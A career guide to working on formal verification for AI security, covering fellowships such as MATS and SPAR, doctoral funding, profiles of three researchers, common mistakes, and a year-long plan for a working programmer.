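MATS, a nonprofit that pairs fellows with AI safety researchers, opens applications for its summer 2027 programme on 17 December 2026. The programme runs from 1 June to 20 August. Fellows get a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, and MATS also covers housing, food and travel. The initial application takes a few hours, including a 20-minute reasoning test, and the coding assessment takes another three to five hours for those who reach it. Earlier rejections don't count against applicants. Applying is therefore a quick, low-risk way to find out how one compares with other candidates.

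Two parts of MATS fit verification especially well. The *Systems Security* track covers the protection of model weights, side channels and secure enclaves, and requires deep knowledge of systems or security. The research stream described in MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)* requires programming experience and mathematical maturity; knowledge of formal methods is useful but optional. Mentors can change between rounds, so applicants should check who is taking part.

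Three months is too short for much verification research, but fellows can apply for more time. For winter 2027, MATS offered extensions of 6 to 12 months, paid at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of fellows who apply for one get it. MATS also reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security. That figure doesn't show how much the fellowship helped them, since MATS selects people who might have found such jobs anyway.

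The closest match to this field was the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship, which Apart Research ran with Atlas Computing from June to September 2026. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* lists a minimum commitment of eight hours a week, no required background, and a deadline of 31 May. The fellowship was unpaid by default, but people who needed a stipend could ask for one. Small teams worked on specification, validation and resistance to attack. *Apr May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026), an issue of Dougherty's newsletter, reports 14 mentors. A related hackathon on 22–24 May let applicants try the work before the deadline. It isn't certain that the fellowship will run again.

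Other programmes are broader, and several of their published deadlines have passed:

- SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* is remote and part-time. Participants choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months with a professional in the field, so they can keep a job.
- Anthropic has had more than 200 people in its fellows programme since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. A four-month version for AI security, which Anthropic opened to people regardless of experience, had a deadline of 12 January 2026.
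- The *AI Security Fellowship* is a four-month, part-time remote programme for experienced cybersecurity professionals. Its last listed deadline was 3 January 2026.
- MATS advertised a residency for experienced researchers, including people moving from neighbouring fields. The winter 2027 intake closed on 31 October 2026.
- OpenAI's safety fellowship offers a stipend and mentorship, in Berkeley or remotely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* lists robustness and oversight of AI agents among its priorities but not formal verification. OpenAI prefers empirical work, so a proposal would need experiments as well as proofs.
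- Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* placed seven students with research teams from 15 June to 21 August 2026. Formal verification was one of the subjects, but the focus was mathematics.

### Funding for a doctorate

Doctoral students usually depend on a university stipend or a supervisor's grant, and outside awards often only supplement that income. For example, the Ethereum Foundation offered nine or ten doctoral students $24,000 each over a year, on top of their existing stipends, for research related to the Ethereum blockchain. Proposals were due on 22 April 2026. This kind of award makes sense for a student who wants to work on AI infrastructure only if the blockchain project teaches skills that carry over, such as verifying compilers or cryptography.

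The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme that brought formal-methods researchers together with researchers from other areas of computing. Every proposal had to explain why formal methods suited its area. NSF has since archived the call, so prospective students should ask a supervisor which grant would pay them and when it ends. They can also ask the supervisor to explain why formal methods suit their own topic.

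### Quinn Dougherty: from self-study to AI security

On an old personal site, *Linear Algebra Done Right in Coq*, Dougherty describes being a composer and theatre artist in Philadelphia between 2013 and 2016. Dougherty later programmed a model of COVID-19's effect on hospitals and studied at a community college, and planned to live at CEEALAR (the EA Hotel), a residential centre in Blackpool, England, from January to July 2021.

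In *My upcoming CEEALAR stay*, Dougherty planned to work about 40 hours a week and spend 60% of that time on Coq until finishing four or five volumes of Software Foundations. Smaller shares were for web programming, a podcast about AI safety papers, writing and university applications. Dougherty published the plan so that others could see any drift from it, and said the main dangers were misjudging motivation and stamina.

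The longer-term aim was to automate some theoretical alignment results within three years and then design proof assistants for machine-learning systems. Instead, the residency supported Dougherty's sceptical 2021 assessment of the career. Dougherty then stayed in the field but turned to AI security. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* explains that the grander vision of guaranteed safe AI now seems "very scifi", and that there is more to gain from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody does by default.

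In 2026 Dougherty, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Quinn, was hiring a formal-methods specialist to help with data centres at security level 5. The ideal hire would build something from existing parts and get it to a user. Dougherty also proposed research projects lasting 90 to 200 days, because the world changes too quickly to choose a five-year focus in advance.

This route cost little and left Dougherty free to change direction, but Dougherty had to keep looking for grants. This is only one successful case, and people who studied alone and then gave up rarely write about it.

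### Jason Gross: a long doctorate with users

Jason Gross, who co-founded Theorem, took the academic route. His *Curriculum vitae* lists a doctorate at MIT from 2013 to 2021, with internships at Microsoft Research and Google during that time. He helped build Fiat Cryptography, a system that generates proven-correct cryptographic code, and at Google he worked on integrating such code into the Chrome browser. His work had users well before he finished the doctorate.

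In the summer of 2019, Gross interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and he joined its staff in 2021. He then led the work on compact proofs. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan (2025) asked him why that work had changed from trying to prove things about networks to grading explanations. Gross answered that proofs are very hard to get. He now thinks it makes much more sense to prove things about what an AI produces, such as code, than about the AI itself.

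His thesis gave him a second reason to start a company. He had found that proof assistants can become so slow on large programs that one proof would have taken an estimated 4 million years to check. Yet he guessed that at most two performance engineers had ever worked on Coq in its roughly 40 years. Someone who had only used Coq for exercises probably wouldn't have noticed this gap.

### Linard Arquint: one useful proof

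Linard Arquint, a verification researcher at the National University of Singapore, explains the move towards AI safety in a Future of Life Institute profile. Arquint sees the same problem in both fields. A system can seem to work without anyone having shown that it does, and with AI a mistake could be irreversible.

A recent project by Arquint is a good model for a portfolio. Arquint asked Claude Code to adapt an existing proof to the code in the Go programming language's standard library that generates private encryption keys. After Claude failed several times, Arquint investigated and found that the code didn't match its specification. Arquint then fixed the code, proved it correct and began working with the Go team to get the changes adopted. An employer can learn more from a project like this than from a proof that worked at once, because the project includes a real system, a diagnosed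 failure and people who may use the result.

### Common mistakes

One mistake is to spend years on a tool before finding anyone who needs what it proves. Dougherty's original plan carried this risk because the proof assistants for machine learning would be useful only if other researchers had worked out what such tools should prove by the time they were built. Asking possible users early avoids this. People tend to agree politely when asked "would verification help you?", so it's better to ask which failure they worry about, what they do about it now, and whether they would run a different version of their software to prevent it.

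Another mistake is to build a portfolio of proofs with weak specifications. Even specialists write weak specifications. Proofs and Intuitions (2026) reports that property-based testing found 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation to be too weak. If each of an applicant's specifications independently had a 10% chance of being too weak, a portfolio of ten would have a 65% chance of containing at least one that was. A single project is enough if it includes the specification, some wrong programs that the specification rejects, and a list of what the proof assumes. Dougherty's test for work done with AI is being able to defend it alone at a whiteboard, and Dougherty admits to almost never passing. Applicants should at least be able to defend the specification this way.

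People also choose long degrees without considering how quickly AI is changing the work. In a study covered in the late-2025 issue of Dougherty's newsletter, AI models' success rate on a set of Dafny verification tasks rose from 68% to 96% within a year. A student who had just begun a doctorate on those tasks would have had little left to improve.

80,000 Hours argues that the decision to do a doctorate shouldn't depend much on when transformative AI arrives, because personal fit matters more, students can do useful work along the way, and dropping out is relatively easy. Its guide is about AI that could transform society by the end of the 2030s, so anyone who expects this much sooner should worry more about the years a doctorate takes. The argument is a good defence of doctorates in general, but it doesn't justify a badly chosen topic. A sensible check is whether the thesis would still matter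 if AI could write every proof in it. A thesis on specifying isolation between AI agents probably would, while one on a faster way to find loop invariants probably wouldn't.

### A plan for about a year

This plan is for a working programmer who can spare eight hours a week for about a year, or about 400 hours in total. They can keep their current job until they have an offer.

1. **Month 1:** Learn property-based testing, do the list-reversal project and look for a loophole in someone else's published specification. If a suitable fellowship is open, apply, since the application costs only a few hours. *Decision:* continue if finding loopholes is enjoyable, or at least gets easier. Otherwise, try a small project in monitoring AI agents before investing more.

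2. **Months 2 to 5:** Learn one verification tool. During the same months, talk to at least five people who build, run or secure AI systems, and write down the failures they describe. *Decision:* by the end of month 5, name one person who wants one particular property proved. If nobody does, choose a different kind of system and ask again before starting a larger project.

3. **Months 6 to 9:** Prove that property for a small but real component, ideally with a mentor from a part-time programme. Show the user the specification in the first fortnight, when it is still easy to change. Publish the result, including anything that failed. *Decision:* check whether the user did anything with it, such as fixing a bug or adopting the new version. If not, find out why, because the answer may be more useful to the next employer than the proof.

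4. **Months 10 to 12:** Apply for several jobs and fellowships. Apply for a doctorate only if research was the best part of the project and a particular supervisor has a topic that would survive better AI provers. *Decision:* take the offer with the best mentor and the clearest user, even if its title doesn't mention verification.

Someone who gets no offers but has a satisfied user has good reason to continue part-time and do another round of applications. If they don't have a satisfied user either, they can use the same programming and testing skills in ordinary software security. They will have learned whether the field suits them in 400 hours rather than five years.
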